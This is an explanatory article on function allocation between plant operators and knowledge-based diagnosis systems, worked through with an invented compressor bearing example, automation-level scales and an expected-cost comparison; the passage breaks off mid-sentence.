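# Dividing industrial decisions between people and knowledge-based systems

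## What knowledge-based systems do in industrial decisions

A knowledge-based system is a computer program that stores expertise in an explicit form people can inspect and uses it to draw conclusions about individual cases. This expertise may include rules, models of equipment, records of past faults or maintenance manuals. Factories and process plants have used these systems since the 1980s to find faults, configure products, plan maintenance and control processes. In most installations, a person decides how to act on the system's conclusion, so the program and the plant's staff share the work of deciding.

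A knowledge-based system consists of a knowledge base, which stores the knowledge, and an inference engine, a general procedure that applies this knowledge to the facts of one case and derives new facts. Because the two are separate, an engineer can correct a rule without rewriting the procedure that uses it. *The Organization of Expert Systems* (Stefik, Aikins and colleagues, 1982), a tutorial for designers, explains that these programs are called knowledge-based because their performance depends critically on the facts and heuristics (rules of thumb) that experts use. The older term "expert system" refers to their purpose, which is to do work that normally needs an expert, while "knowledge-based" refers to how they are built.

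### A compressor with a suspect bearing

Suppose a plant runs a large air compressor with vibration and temperature sensors on its bearings, the rings of steel balls that carry the shaft. A diagnosis system reads the sensors and reports a bearing fault. The shift crew must then decide whether to stop the machine and lose production, or keep running it when that may wreck the shaft.

Bearing damage shows up as a frequency. Every time a ball rolls over a pit in the outer ring there is a small knock, and the shaft speed and the bearing's geometry fix the rate of the knocks. For *n* balls of diameter *d*, set on a circle of diameter *D* and pressing squarely on the rings, with the shaft turning *f* times a second, the rate is

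outer-ring frequency = (n/2) × f × (1 − d/D)

For a pit in the inner ring, the expression is the same but with a plus sign. With nine balls, d/D of 0.2 and 50 turns a second, outer-ring damage produces 180 knocks a second and inner-ring damage 270. *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools* (2026), a study of language models in fault diagnosis, uses this kind of correspondence in its prompts, which give one characteristic frequency each for the outer ring, the inner ring, the balls and the cage that spaces them.

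Three rules are enough for a small knowledge base. The limits in them, like the readings that follow, are invented for illustration.

```
R1  IF   the vibration spectrum has a peak within 2% of the
         outer-ring frequency
    THEN the outer ring is damaged

R2  IF   the outer ring is damaged
    AND  bearing temperature has exceeded 85 °C for 30 minutes
    THEN the damage is advancing

R3  IF   the damage is advancing
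    AND  overall vibration exceeds 7 mm/s
    THEN recommend stopping the compressor to inspect the bearing
```

The sensors show a peak at 181 Hz, a temperature that has stayed above 85 °C for 40 minutes, and overall vibration of 7.8 mm/s. The inference engine compares these facts with the conditions of each rule. Only R1 applies at the start, since 181 is within 2% of 180, and it adds the fact that the outer ring is damaged. That fact completes the conditions of R2, whose conclusion completes those of R3. Engineers call this forward chaining because the engine works from the readings towards a conclusion. In backward chaining, the engine starts from a possible conclusion, such as the need for a stop, and searches for the readings that would establish it, prompting the user to enter any that are missing.

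The operator, who runs the plant on shift, sees the conclusion together with the rules that led to it:

```
Outer-ring damage, advancing. Recommend stopping to inspect.
  R3: damage is advancing (R2); vibration 7.8 mm/s, limit 7
  R2: outer ring is damaged (R1); above 85 °C for 40 min, limit 30
  R1: peak at 181 Hz, expected 180
```

Such a rule trace can serve as an explanation, a use that goes back to MYCIN, a 1970s program that advised physicians on bacterial infections. Scott, Clancey and colleagues described two of its commands in *Methods for Generating Explanations*. When MYCIN asked whether a patient had caught an infection in hospital, the physician could type WHY to see the program's current goal, the facts already established and the rule that needed the answer. HOW showed the rules behind an established fact, but for a laboratory stain result it showed only "You said so" and the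 number of the question the physician had answered.

The compressor's trace also ends at the sensor reading. If the temperature probe has drifted, the recommendation may be wrong even though every line of the trace is in order. The trace also does not explain why the limit is 85 °C. An operator can use it to check the reasoning steps, but the readings and limits need to be checked by other means.

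### Fixed programs and learned models

The compressor also has a controller that cuts the power if vibration passes a higher limit. The controller runs a fixed control program. Engineers write the condition and its consequence directly into the code, often in ladder logic, a notation modelled on relay circuits. Choosing the limit took expertise, but the program has no separate store of knowledge that a technician could consult or extend, and it gives no diagnosis.

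A model trained only on data, such as thousands of labelled vibration recordings, might return "outer-ring damage, 93%". It stores what it has learned as numerical weights, so nobody can open it and read a statement about 180 Hz. *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, guidance from the American and Australian cyber-security agencies (CISA and ASD's ACSC) and seven partner bodies, lists this opacity among the risks for plants because it makes errors harder to diagnose and correct and the system harder to audit.

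Many systems mix these approaches. *A Survey of Predictive Maintenance* (2019) describes a bearing-fault system whose rules came automatically from numerical data, and steel plants have combined rules with neural networks since the early 1990s. Rules that software extracts from data still count as a knowledge base if a person can read and correct them.

Rules are easy to read, but they do not adjust when operating conditions change, as *Dependability of Sensor Networks for Industrial Prognostics and Health Management* (2017) points out. Engineers must therefore add another rule for each new condition they meet, and ten yes-or-no conditions can combine in 1,024 ways. The paper adds that a rule-based system is only as good as its developers.

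### Advisory mode and closed loop

R3 ends in a recommendation. In advisory mode, the recommendation appears on a screen, and the operator decides and acts. In a closed loop, the conclusion goes straight to the equipment, so R3 would cut the power without anyone approving that particular stop. Both modes can use the same rules, but only advisory mode gives a person a chance to catch an error before it reaches the machine.

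Plants use some systems to advise operators and others to control equipment. In the scheme that CISA and ASD's ACSC use, some local controllers run small pre-trained models, for instance to hold equipment in a known safe state, while site-level systems give recommendations to operators. Language models mostly belong to the business network, well away from the controllers, and the agencies write that they "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". However, some blast-furnace systems and, more recently, language-model agents (programs in which a language model plans steps and calls tools) have acted on the plant rather than only giving advice.

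### The decisions they support

Six kinds of decision account for most of the industrial work. The table shows the usual arrangement in advisory mode.

| Decision | What the system receives | What it returns | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault diagnosis | Sensor readings, alarms, symptoms that a technician enters | A likely fault and the next test or repair | The operator stops the machine or keeps it running; a technician repairs it |
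| Process control | Continuous measurements of temperature, flow or composition | A warning or a new setting | The operator changes the setting |
| Product configuration | A customer's requirements and the constraints on which parts fit together | A complete parts list, or the conflicts in the order | An engineer approves the list and the factory builds from it |
| Maintenance planning | Equipment condition, repair history, service intervals | Jobs with proposed dates | The maintenance planner releases the work |
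| Scheduling | Orders, due dates, available machines and staff | A sequence of jobs for each machine | The production planner issues the schedule |
| Quality inspection | Measurements or images, and the product specification | Accept, reject or hold, with the requirement that failed | The inspector releases or blocks the product |

Diagnosis is the most familiar of these and is harder than the compressor example suggests. Stefik and colleagues noted that one fault can mask the symptoms of another, faults come and go, the diagnostic equipment can itself fail, and some measurements are expensive or dangerous to take. They also pointed out that alarm conditions in monitoring often depend on context. A vibration level that is normal while a compressor starts up may be a warning an hour later.

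Most of a decision can still be open after a system correctly detects a fault. In *DiagnosticIQ*, De Silva, Patel and colleagues (2026) studied 118 rules that engineers had written for monitoring equipment, mainly the air handlers, chillers and boilers of large buildings. Each rule gives a set of conditions on sensor readings and a list of things worth checking if those conditions all hold for a set time. When a rule fires, the technician may have to work out whether the cause is a broken valve, a closed isolation valve or a slipping belt, because the rule does not show which. According to De Silva and colleagues, detection already works well and the bottleneck is in the response.

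Configuration and planning pose another kind of problem, in which the number of possible solutions is very large and one choice restricts others. Stefik and colleagues observed that designers of large products easily forget why they made a decision, and recommended that the system record the reasons. The best-known industrial case is XCON, which configured computer orders at Digital Equipment Corporation. Feigenbaum (1988), in *The Rise of the Expert Company*, discussed Digital and the truck maker Navistar under the heading of enlarging customer choice, and Nippon-Kokan Steel and Westinghouse under preserving, using and selling expertise. These headings suggest what companies of that decade hoped to gain from such systems.

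Scheduling systems often receive little information about workers. *Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0* (Pereira, Ferreira and Paulo, 2026), a survey of research on adapting production to workers, reports that conventional models treat workers as standard resources with a fixed rate of work. A schedule can satisfy every constraint in such a model and still be unworkable at the end of a long shift.

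### How the stored knowledge has changed form

Early systems relied on rules alone. Smith (1985) reported in *Representation in Knowledge-Based Systems* that systems of the time tended to combine rules with objects, constraints and procedures, partly to make the systems cheaper to build and maintain.

Equipment models describe how a machine works rather than list the signs of particular faults. *Survey on Foundation Models for Prognostics and Health Management* (2023) separates knowledge of structure (the components and their connections) from knowledge of principles and equations, such as how a machine converts energy. An equation for the compressor could predict the outlet temperature from the inlet temperature and the pressures. A gap between the predicted and measured temperatures would then point to a problem, even if nobody had written a rule for it.

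Case-based systems store past faults with their remedies and retrieve the ones most like the present fault. *A Logic and Adaptive Approach for Efficient Diagnosis Systems using CBR* (2012) lists examples for industrial printers, Boeing 737 engines and GE Transportation locomotives. Technicians can often describe what happened last time even when they struggle to state a general rule.

A knowledge graph links machines, components, error codes, causes and repairs in a network that a program can follow from one item to the next. It is usually built on an ontology, a formal vocabulary of the things in a field and their relations. *Artificial Intelligence Approaches for Predictive Maintenance in the Steel Industry* (2024) traces the industry's knowledge-based systems from rule-based supervision and control in 1988 to an ontology of cold rolling that researchers published in 2021. In 2023 they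 combined the ontology with a learned classifier to schedule maintenance.

The newest form, retrieval-augmented generation, leaves much of the knowledge in ordinary documents. A search program finds passages relevant to a question, and a language model writes an answer from them. People can inspect the documents but not the model's own contribution to the answer, so links back to the source matter.

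### In use and on trial in 2026

Rules written by engineers are in routine production use, and De Silva and colleagues name Oracle's maintenance software among the products that run them. *SuSi-RAG* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives a detailed account of a maintenance assistant that combines a knowledge graph with a language model and had run on an active production line at one Bosch factory for more than eight months.

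A technician types a question about a fault. A language model extracts the fields it can find, such as station, component, error code and a description of the fault, and the system compares them with the same fields in each past maintenance record. Maintenance experts set the weights at 0.40 for the description, 0.15 each for component and error code, and 0.10 each for station, process and line. For example, a question might give only a description and a station. If a record with all six fields filled in has the same station and a description similarity of 0.8, its raw score is 0.40 × 0.8 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.42. The system then divides this by 1 + (1/2 − 1/6), because two of the six fields match, which gives 0.315. This penalty keeps a record from ranking first because of a single chance match. Two further ranking methods adjust the order, and the language model writes its answer from the best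 record, with links to the sources.

On 26 test questions, the assistant ranked the correct document first 25 times, compared with 16 for an ordinary text-search version. On 23 of those questions, experts gave its answers 84.1% of the maximum score, compared with 44.9% for the text-search version. On the production line, the assistant had given 10,664 answers by April 2026. Users flagged 529, and experts confirmed that 400 of these were wrong, or 3.75% of all answers. Nobody checked the rest, so Zhang and colleagues present 96.25% as an upper bound on accuracy. The true figure is probably lower. The test ratings were 12 points below that bound, even though experts gave credit for partly correct answers, and a technician who lacks the expertise to solve a fault may not notice a plausible wrong answer.

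Much of the other work with language models has not reached this stage. *Where is My Troubleshooting Procedure?* (Rossi, Filomeno and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments on finding procedures in the manuals of Fincantieri, which builds complex naval systems. *Reducing Technician Search Burden* (2026) presents a research tool for searching the maintenance manual of the Cessna 172, a light aircraft. Xia's doctoral thesis from Stuttgart, *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026), demonstrates agents that plan and control production tasks in prototypes. Xia lists the continued need for people in safety-critical conditions as a limitation.

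### The usual assumption about who contributes what

Designers who choose advisory mode commonly assume that the system supplies consistent expertise while the person supplies context, judgement and responsibility. The compressor example shows why this idea is appealing. The three rules give the same result at any hour, and the operator may know things that are not in the knowledge base. For example, a fitter may have greased the bearing an hour ago, which can warm it for a while, or the standby compressor may be dismantled.

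Each half of this assumption is open to doubt. A system can be consistently wrong, and language models are not reliably consistent, because their developers usually build some randomness into the output. When De Silva and colleagues inverted the conditions in their questions, the leading model still chose the original answer, which was now wrong, 63% of the time. Nine practitioners averaged 45.0% on a sample of the benchmark's multiple-choice questions. A written test leaves out the sight and sound of the machine, so it probably understates what a technician can do in a familiar plant, but the result does not support the idea that the person at the screen can always correct the system. People also need a way to contribute context, and Pereira and colleagues found that workers almost never take part in the adaptive processes that alter their own tasks and workloads. A company can also assign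 responsibility to an operator who has neither the time nor the information to judge the recommendation.

The assumption is better treated as a claim about joint performance, that the operator and the system together should make better decisions about the compressor than either would alone. Testing this claim means scoring the operator alone, the system alone and the two together on a set of cases with known right answers. The Bosch study includes a score for the system alone, on 23 questions, but none for a technician with or without it.

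## Splitting a decision into tasks and assigning them

The decision to stop a compressor involves several smaller tasks. Someone or something has to notice that the vibration has changed, find the cause, judge how long the compressor can keep running, choose a response, carry it out and check that it worked. Function allocation means deciding which of these tasks go to people, which to machines and which to both.

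### Four steps, worked through for the compressor

The designer first lists the tasks in order. In 1976 Jens Rasmussen, a Danish researcher on the control of industrial plants, drew a general version of such a list, the decision ladder. Rasmussen and Goodstein (1987), in *Decision Support in Supervisory Control of High-Risk Industrial Systems*, describe how the decision maker goes up the ladder by observing the plant, identifying its state, working out what this implies and ranking the goals, then comes down it by planning and acting. Experienced people skip many of these steps and go straight from a familiar sign to a familiar response, and expert systems often store these shortcuts as rules. The ladder ends with action, so the designer should add a final task, checking the result.

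The designer then records the data, knowledge, time and authority each task needs. Authority is easy to forget, but Martin, Kivinen and colleagues (1991) wrote in *Appropriate Automation: Integrating Technical, Human, Organizational, Economic and Cultural Factors* that people can carry responsibility only if they have both the knowledge to master a situation and the authority to act on it. Next, the designer assigns each task, tests the assignments on realistic cases and revises them.

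The table is a first draft for the compressor. The times and the 11 mm/s limit are invented for illustration.

| Task | Data and knowledge | Time | Authority | First assignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the change | Vibration and temperature; normal values for this machine | Minutes | None | System |
| Identify the fault | Vibration spectrum; bearing geometry; recent work on the machine | 10 minutes | None | System proposes, operator checks |
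| Judge how long it can run | Trend since the fault appeared; earlier failures of this bearing | 30 minutes | None | System and maintenance technician |
| Weigh the consequences | Orders due; state of the standby compressor; danger to people nearby | 30 minutes | None | Operator |
| Choose a response | Results of the tasks above | 1 hour | To halt production | Shift supervisor |
| Stop the machine | Shutdown procedure | Minutes | To operate the compressor | Operator |
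| Cut the power above 11 mm/s | Vibration reading | Under a second | Plant engineers grant it in advance | Controller |
| Check the result | Inspection of the bearing; readings after restart | Next day | To open the machine | Technician |

Two of these assignments leave little choice, though the others are debatable. No person can react quickly enough to cut the power, and the system cannot compare the harm of a late order with that of a wrecked shaft because its knowledge base covers neither.

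The designer tests the draft by following a past or imagined event down the table. Suppose the outer ring has a small pit that has not grown for months. A fitter greases the bearing, which then runs hot for 40 minutes, and the system reports that the damage is advancing. The operator knows about the greasing but can only choose "accept" or "refuse" on the screen, so the knowledge base never receives this information and the same warning returns after every greasing. The draft needs a place to enter recent maintenance and a rule that uses it.

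In another test, the damage is real, but only the shift supervisor may halt production, and the supervisor is at home. The night operator has the necessary data and knowledge but spends half an hour trying to reach the supervisor by telephone. The plant could give the operator authority to stop the machine, either immediately or if nobody answers within ten minutes. Either change could save the shaft without changing the diagnosis.

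*Function allocation in complex systems* (2013) recommends making allocation an explicit stage early in design and involving end users in it. An operator might well have noticed the missing entry for greasing at the first meeting, when it would have been easy to add.

### The Fitts list

The best-known guide to filling in the last column comes from a 1951 report on air navigation and traffic control, which the psychologist Paul Fitts edited and wrote with nine colleagues. It contains a list of eleven statements about what people and the machines of the time each did better. De Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, reproduce all eleven, which in shortened form are these:

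| People did better at | Machines did better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | Responding quickly and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing large amounts of information for long periods and recalling what is relevant | Deductive reasoning, including calculation |
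| Inductive reasoning | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

Read literally, the list means a designer should automate whatever machines do better and give the rest to people. This looks sensible for the compressor, because the inference engine deduces conclusions from R1 to R3 and the operator exercises judgement. But some entries are out of date. A maintenance database now holds more repair history than any fitter can remember, and programs that learn from examples do a form of inductive reasoning. Fitts and his colleagues referred to "present-day machines" and warned that nobody could foresee what machines might do later.

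Nehemiah Jordan raised a more basic objection in 1963. He accepted the facts in the list but thought it wrong to compare people and machines on the same terms. If engineers can describe a human task exactly enough to compare it with a machine's performance, they can in principle build a machine to do it, so designers who rely on the comparison will always end up removing the person. Jordan saw the two as complementary, because people are flexible but inconsistent and machines are the reverse. On this view, the designer asks what the operator and the system need from each other, as the greasing example shows.

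Martin and colleagues applied the same idea to expert systems because they feared that companies would otherwise overestimate these systems and ignore whatever did not fit into them. For example, an operator might hear an odd rattle from the compressor but find no field on the screen in which to report it.

Sidney Dekker and David Woods argued in 2002 that people and computers have no fixed strengths and weaknesses on which a designer could base the division of tasks, because automating a task changes the work around it. They advised developers to focus on making automation work well with people instead of on which tasks to give each.

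There is some evidence that automating tasks changes the operator's remaining work. Knee and Schryver (1989), in *Operator Role Definition and Human System Integration*, cite Crossman's research on process control, in which automation reduced the operator's routine work but made the remaining decisions considerably more complicated. They add that manual work supplies cues for thinking. An operator who walks past the compressor every hour hears it and feels the heat from the casing. Once sensors replace these rounds, the operator still has to judge whether a warning is plausible, but has only the screen to go on and may in time lose the skill of judging by ear. Knee and Schryver also describe a study by Roth and colleagues in which technicians diagnosed equipment faults with an expert system. Technicians whose role was only to supply information and follow directions got worse results with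 the system, because they were too passive to help in situations its designers had not foreseen.

### Why the list persists

Fitts himself wrote in 1962 that trying to make a list had been "trivial and somewhat misleading", yet designers and researchers kept using it. De Winter and Dodou cite a 1997 review in which the list and its variants were still the most widely used allocation technique among practitioners. Knee and Schryver thought the list had had little effect on actual designs because engineers cannot easily turn a phrase like "reasons inductively" into a requirement. Both observations may be right if few projects used any formal technique.

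De Winter and Dodou explain the list's survival mainly by its simplicity and wide scope. More detailed methods tend to work only for narrow applications, and some require elaborate calculations for simple tasks. The list gives a designer an explicit answer on whether to automate a particular task, whereas theories of complementarity describe good cooperation without giving such an answer. The list's answers also agree with much of industrial practice, in which machines gather data and run automatic controls while operators diagnose, plan and decide.

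This defence is less convincing for knowledge-based systems, which take on the diagnosis and planning that the older pattern left to people. De Winter and Dodou also treat the list as a scientific theory that explains allocations already made, not as the guide that engineers need when they have yet to assign the tasks.

A recent experiment supports part of the list. Mol, Prendergast and colleagues (2025), in *Fitts' List Revisited*, asked 26 people to remove simulated surface damage with a tool on a robot arm, which requires positioning the tool and pressing it down. When the person positioned the tool and the robot pressed, in line with the list, participants wore away less of the undamaged surface than when the roles were reversed, and took about as long. Neither split did better than fully manual work, although participants found the first more useful and less tiring. The work went fastest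 when the robot did both jobs and the person watched for mistakes. This was a short physical task in a laboratory, so it offers little guidance on who should diagnose a bearing.

Other general methods have had similar problems. Kaliardos and Hansman (1999), in *Semi-Structured Decision Processes*, classify the Fitts list as comparison allocation and describe two alternatives. Leftover allocation automates everything that engineers can automate and gives people the rest. Economic allocation, which includes calculating expected costs, chooses the division that scores highest on some overall measure.

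Kaliardos and Hansman found that these methods seldom succeed in real projects, and they give three common explanations. Designers can rarely define "best" for a whole system, they lack good models of how operators think, and they cannot easily foresee how one assignment will affect the rest of the work. The tasks left to people, for example, often consist of watching a screen, and people who do nothing else become bored and lose track of what is happening.

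### Levels and stages of automation

Most tasks in the compressor table could involve both the system and a person, and the word "both" does not tell a designer who acts first or what happens when nobody responds. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank addressed this in 1978, in a study of remotely controlled undersea vehicles, with a scale of ten levels of automation. In the form that later authors usually repeat, the computer:

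1. offers no help, and the person decides and acts alone;
2. offers a complete set of alternatives;
3. narrows them down to a few;
4. suggests one;
5. carries out that suggestion if the person approves;
6. gives the person a limited time to veto it before acting;
7. acts, then always informs the person;
8. acts, and informs the person only if asked;
9. acts, and informs the person only if it is programmed to do so in that case;
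10. decides and acts without regard to the person.

The compressor system is at level 4, since R3 recommends a stop and the operator carries it out. Adding a "confirm" button that makes the system stop the compressor would move the system to level 5. Level 6 might look almost the same on the screen, with a countdown beside the button, but if the operator is out in the plant, the compressor stops at level 6 and keeps running at level 5.

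A single level of automation doesn't show which parts of a decision are automated. Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens proposed in 2000 that designers set a separate level for each of four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action. A designer can then automate the analysis of a compressor's readings without automating the action of stopping it. In the compressor example, the first two stages are highly automated because sensors collect the readings and the rules interpret them. The system only recommends a decision in the third stage and does nothing in the fourth. The controller that cuts the power to the same machine is highly automated in all four stages.

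However, a designer can use these scales to classify the compressor as level 4, but not to decide whether it should be. Level 6 could be reasonable with a ten-minute countdown but reckless with a ten-second one, yet both designs are rated the same. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens therefore added tests from outside the scale. They wanted designers to examine first how a proposed level would affect the operator's workload, awareness and skill, and then how reliable the automation was and how serious the consequences of its errors would be.

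### The kind of thinking a task requires

Rasmussen also distinguished three kinds of behaviour by how familiar the situation is. *Do We Have the Knowledge We Need?* (Marx, Maia Avelino and colleagues, 2026) summarises them in the context of manufacturing decisions. Skill-based behaviour covers routine tasks that take little conscious effort, such as easing a valve open by feel. In rule-based behaviour, a person recognises the situation and follows an explicit procedure. Knowledge-based behaviour begins when no procedure fits and the person has to work from the goal and an understanding of the plant.

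Rasmussen's term "knowledge-based behaviour" is easy to confuse with "knowledge-based system". A knowledge-based system with rules like R1 to R3 does what Rasmussen would call rule-based work. If the vibration spectrum shows a strong peak at 140 Hz, which matches neither ring of the bearing, none of the rules applies. The operator then has to reason about what else in the machine could produce 140 knocks a second, which is what Rasmussen means by knowledge-based behaviour.

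According to Marx and colleagues, Rasmussen showed that people make fewer errors when they follow procedures than when they have to reason through a problem. If a system takes over the familiar faults, a larger share of the operator's remaining cases will therefore be the kind in which people make the most mistakes. This division may still be worthwhile, but a designer who assigns unusual faults to the operator also has to provide drawings, trends and time to think.

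### The designer as a third party

Rasmussen and Goodstein, in an argument they first presented at a conference in 1985, assigned tasks to the designer as well as to the operator and the automatic control system. The designer decides in advance, by choosing limits, writing procedures and shaping the operators' training. For example, when the controller cuts the power at 11 mm/s, it carries out a decision that an engineer may have made ten years earlier.

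Designers cannot foresee every disturbance, so they need someone on site who can take over. Rasmussen and Goodstein describe the operator's work in such a case as completing the design for a situation that the designers did not analyse. Similarly, Kaliardos and Hansman write that when designers do not understand part of a decision well enough to specify it, they leave it open until the system is running. The designers give up control, but the system becomes more flexible.

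The three parties sometimes divide the work by pursuing separate goals. Automatic protection prevents disaster, while the operator keeps production going within the limits the protection allows. Each then needs to know little about the other's reasoning. But designers are seldom completely sure of their automatic protection, so they tell operators to watch it and step in if it fails. Operators can do this well only if they know why the protection is there.

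Rasmussen and Goodstein observed that manuals usually explain how equipment works, while the reasons for design choices remain in company habits, old meeting minutes or the memories of people who have changed jobs. The 85 °C limit in rule R2, for example, comes without a reason. An engineer may have chosen it to make the bearing's grease last, and then another hour at 90 °C might only mean regreasing it early. But if the engineer chose it because the bearing's internal clearance closes up as it heats, the same hour could seize the shaft. The rule is identical in both cases, so an operator deciding whether to override it needs to know which reason applies.

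Rasmussen and Goodstein advised designers to give operators the designers' own models and calculating tools, so that operators and the computer could work out responses to unforeseen events together. This would replace the common practice of trying to plan for ever more of these events. They also suggested an expert system that would store the reasons behind a design, and cited studies in which the information people needed to carry out a procedure was typically not enough for them to notice and correct errors.

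Their account of emergencies also changes the compressor table. In a serious disturbance, the crew should first consider the consequences for safety and production and decide whether to put the plant into a safer state. They should then check whether other equipment can take over, and usually search for the physical cause last. The draft table puts "identify the fault" near the top because the system is best at that. In an emergency, the operator should be able to start the standby compressor without waiting for a diagnosis.

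### Lessons from nuclear control rooms

In the early 1980s the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission paid for two years of research on dividing control tasks between operators and automatic equipment. *A Methodology for Allocating Nuclear Power Plant Control Functions* (Pulliam, Price and colleagues, 1983) reported that the researchers had found no proven method, and certainly none for mainly mental tasks. Their company had earlier searched the records of American defence projects, where regulations required function allocation, and found none that had done it systematically for a whole system.

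Early carmakers managed without a method for dividing tasks between driver and car. Pulliam and colleagues describe how several hundred makers put thousands of models on the road over thirty years. The designers drove the cars themselves, a new design took 6 to 18 months to reach a road test, and by the 1920s the controls were much like those of today. A nuclear plant, by contrast, takes years to build and contains thousands of instruments, and its designers will never operate it. By the time anyone discovers a bad division of tasks, it is built into the hardware. Many industrial systems lie between the two. Engineers can change a rule in the compressor's knowledge base in an afternoon, but a missing sensor or a badly placed control panel may stay for decades.

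Pulliam and colleagues recommended a repeated cycle of proposal and test. The design team first picks out the tasks that must go to a machine because of regulations, a hostile environment or the reaction time required. Next it picks out those that must go to people, such as developing a strategy or deciding what an event means. The team does this for the whole system, then for its parts, and divides the remaining tasks by judgement. The resulting division is a hypothesis that the team still has to test.

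The team then tests the hypothesis by checking whether people can do their tasks as quickly and reliably as the plant needs, and whether the tasks form a coherent job that an operator would accept. If an assignment fails, the team changes it. Early in a project the team has to test by reasoning on paper, but once it has a mock-up or prototype it can watch people use it. Pulliam and colleagues wanted the team to include at least one human-factors specialist and one design engineer. They also wanted a written record of each decision and its reasons.

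*The Allocation of Functions in Man-Machine Systems*, Price and Pulliam's short account of the same work, adds some practical lessons. The division of tasks determines what training, procedures and staff the plant will need, so planning for these cannot wait until the design is complete. Operators also need to see what the automation is doing, and the computer needs information about the operators' interventions and their purpose. Without this information, a diagnosis system could mistake a planned reduction in compressor load for a falling trend in the damage.

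The recommendation to test and revise comes from experience in engineering design. Pulliam and colleagues did not show that plants divided in this way ran more safely, and they did not expect their procedure to be a final solution. Knee and Schryver wrote in 1989 that no general method for assigning tasks had emerged, and ten years later Kaliardos and Hansman still found no single accepted strategy. Whatever method a team uses, it can at least find bad assignments by testing them on real cases.

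### A framework for AI systems in companies

Marx and colleagues at ETH Zurich returned to the problem in 2026 because companies are giving AI systems more decisions. They divide an action into four stages. A trigger starts the action, a decision follows, and execution changes something in the company. An optional control stage can check either the decision or its execution. At each stage, responsibility can lie mainly with a person, mainly with the system, or with both.

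Their main addition to the older methods is to make the assignment depend on what knowledge the company has and whether the AI system can use it. They distinguish five types of knowledge, shown here with examples for the compressor.

| Type of knowledge | Question it answers | Compressor example |
|---|---|---|
| Historical | What happened? | Past vibration readings and repairs |
| Semantic | What is the case? | The bearing has nine balls and sits at the drive end |
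| Predictive | What will probably happen? | Damage like this usually gets worse within a week |
| Normative | What may I do? | Nobody opens the casing until an electrician has isolated the motor |
| Procedural | How do I do it? | The shutdown sequence |

Marx and colleagues think that industry collects too much historical and procedural knowledge and too little semantic and normative knowledge. The three compressor rules fit this complaint. They lead to a recommendation to stop the machine, but don't specify who may stop it or when stopping is forbidden.

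Four features of the problem also affect the assignment: whether the situation is routine, how severe the consequences are, how clear the goal is and how many solutions are possible. AI systems can search a larger range of solutions than people can, but they perform poorly without a defined, measurable goal. A person or program that Marx and colleagues call the orchestrator uses these features and the available knowledge to divide the work, and can change the division when conditions change.

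One of the two cases Marx and colleagues describe is the inspection of painted car parts. When a part arrives, the system decides whether the paint has a defect, then removes the part or passes it on. They assign the whole task to the system because the company has thousands of labelled examples, the task is routine with a clear goal, only two answers are possible, and a mistake does limited harm. When a new type of part arrives, the system still decides and sorts, but a person checks the results. If the system makes too many mistakes, the company can retrain it with the inspector's corrections or give it an explicit definition of a defect, such as a scratch or missing paint.

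The other case is choosing a site for a new factory after a geopolitical change. The relevant knowledge is scattered over national statistics, logistics models, tax rules and estimates of the effect on the brand. The situation is new, there are many possible sites, and a mistake is expensive and hard to undo. The system can screen locations and challenge the managers' reasoning, provided the company has written down its selection criteria or defined terms such as "political stability". People keep the final decision, partly because dealing with everyone the factory affects requires a sense of social norms. Marx and colleagues describe the goal in this case as clear and measurable, but that is doubtful when a company has to weigh lower taxes against damage to its brand.

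They also propose that a system should compare each new problem with its knowledge and request human help when it finds a gap. This would work for the unexplained 140 Hz peak, which matches no rule, but not for the greased bearing, where the readings satisfy the conditions of R2 and the system would find no gap.

The work is a position paper that uses both problems, which Marx and colleagues had seen in manufacturing companies, to illustrate the framework. It reports no experiment comparing the framework's assignments with any others. The framework also does not specify how to weigh the features when they support different assignments, so two competent engineers could apply it to the same compressor and reach opposite answers. For example, a bearing fault is fairly routine and the crew has only a few possible responses, which is a reason to give the system more responsibility. But a wrong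 decision could wreck the shaft or stop production unnecessarily, which is a reason to give the operator more.

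## Working out whether the person, the system or both should decide

Two engineers who disagree about the compressor can estimate how often the person and the system make each kind of mistake and how much money it costs. They can then choose the arrangement with the lowest expected total cost. The estimates are usually rough, but the calculation shows which ones the choice depends on.

### Hit rate, false-alarm rate and base rate

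Suppose the diagnosis system checks the bearing at regular intervals and either reports a fault or reports nothing. Its hit rate is the share of real faults that it reports. Its false-alarm rate is the share of checks on a healthy bearing in which it reports a fault. The base rate is the share of all checks in which the bearing is faulty.

In this invented compressor example, the base rate of bearing faults is 2%, the hit rate 95% and the false-alarm rate 5%. In 1,000 checks, the bearing is faulty 20 times and healthy 980 times. The system reports 19 of the 20 faults, but it also reports faults in 49 of the healthy cases. Only 19 of its 68 reports, or 28%, are right, which may surprise an operator who has read "95%" in the supplier's brochure.

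### Comparing expected costs

Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, proposed a simple criterion for choosing between a person and an automatic system. It needs the rates of misses and false alarms for both, the base rate, and the costs and benefits of right and wrong decisions. Kaza, Le Ny and Mahajan (2025), in *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams*, write out a calculation of this kind for a system that can pass cases to a person. In simplified notation, one decision has this expected cost:

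```
expected cost = k + p × [ h × C_hit + (1 − h) × C_miss ]
                  + (1 − p) × [ f × C_false + (1 − f) × C_quiet ]
```

| Symbol | Meaning | Value for the compressor |
|---|---|---|
| p | Probability of a fault | 0.02 before a report, 0.28 after one |
| h | Hit rate of whoever decides | 0.95 for the system |
| f | False-alarm rate of whoever decides | 0.05 for the system |
| C_hit | Cost of stopping for a real fault | 40,000 euros |
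| C_miss | Cost of a failure in service | 600,000 euros |
| C_false | Cost of a needless stop | 40,000 euros |
| C_quiet | Cost of rightly letting the machine run | 0 |
| k | Cost of making the decision | 5,000 euros for a person's check, 0 for the system |

If the system stops the compressor on every report, each report costs 40,000 euros, because a stop costs the same with or without a fault. The plant could instead send a technician to inspect the bearing while it runs. For a technician who catches 90% of the reported faults and stops the machine needlessly in 20% of the false reports, the cost per report is

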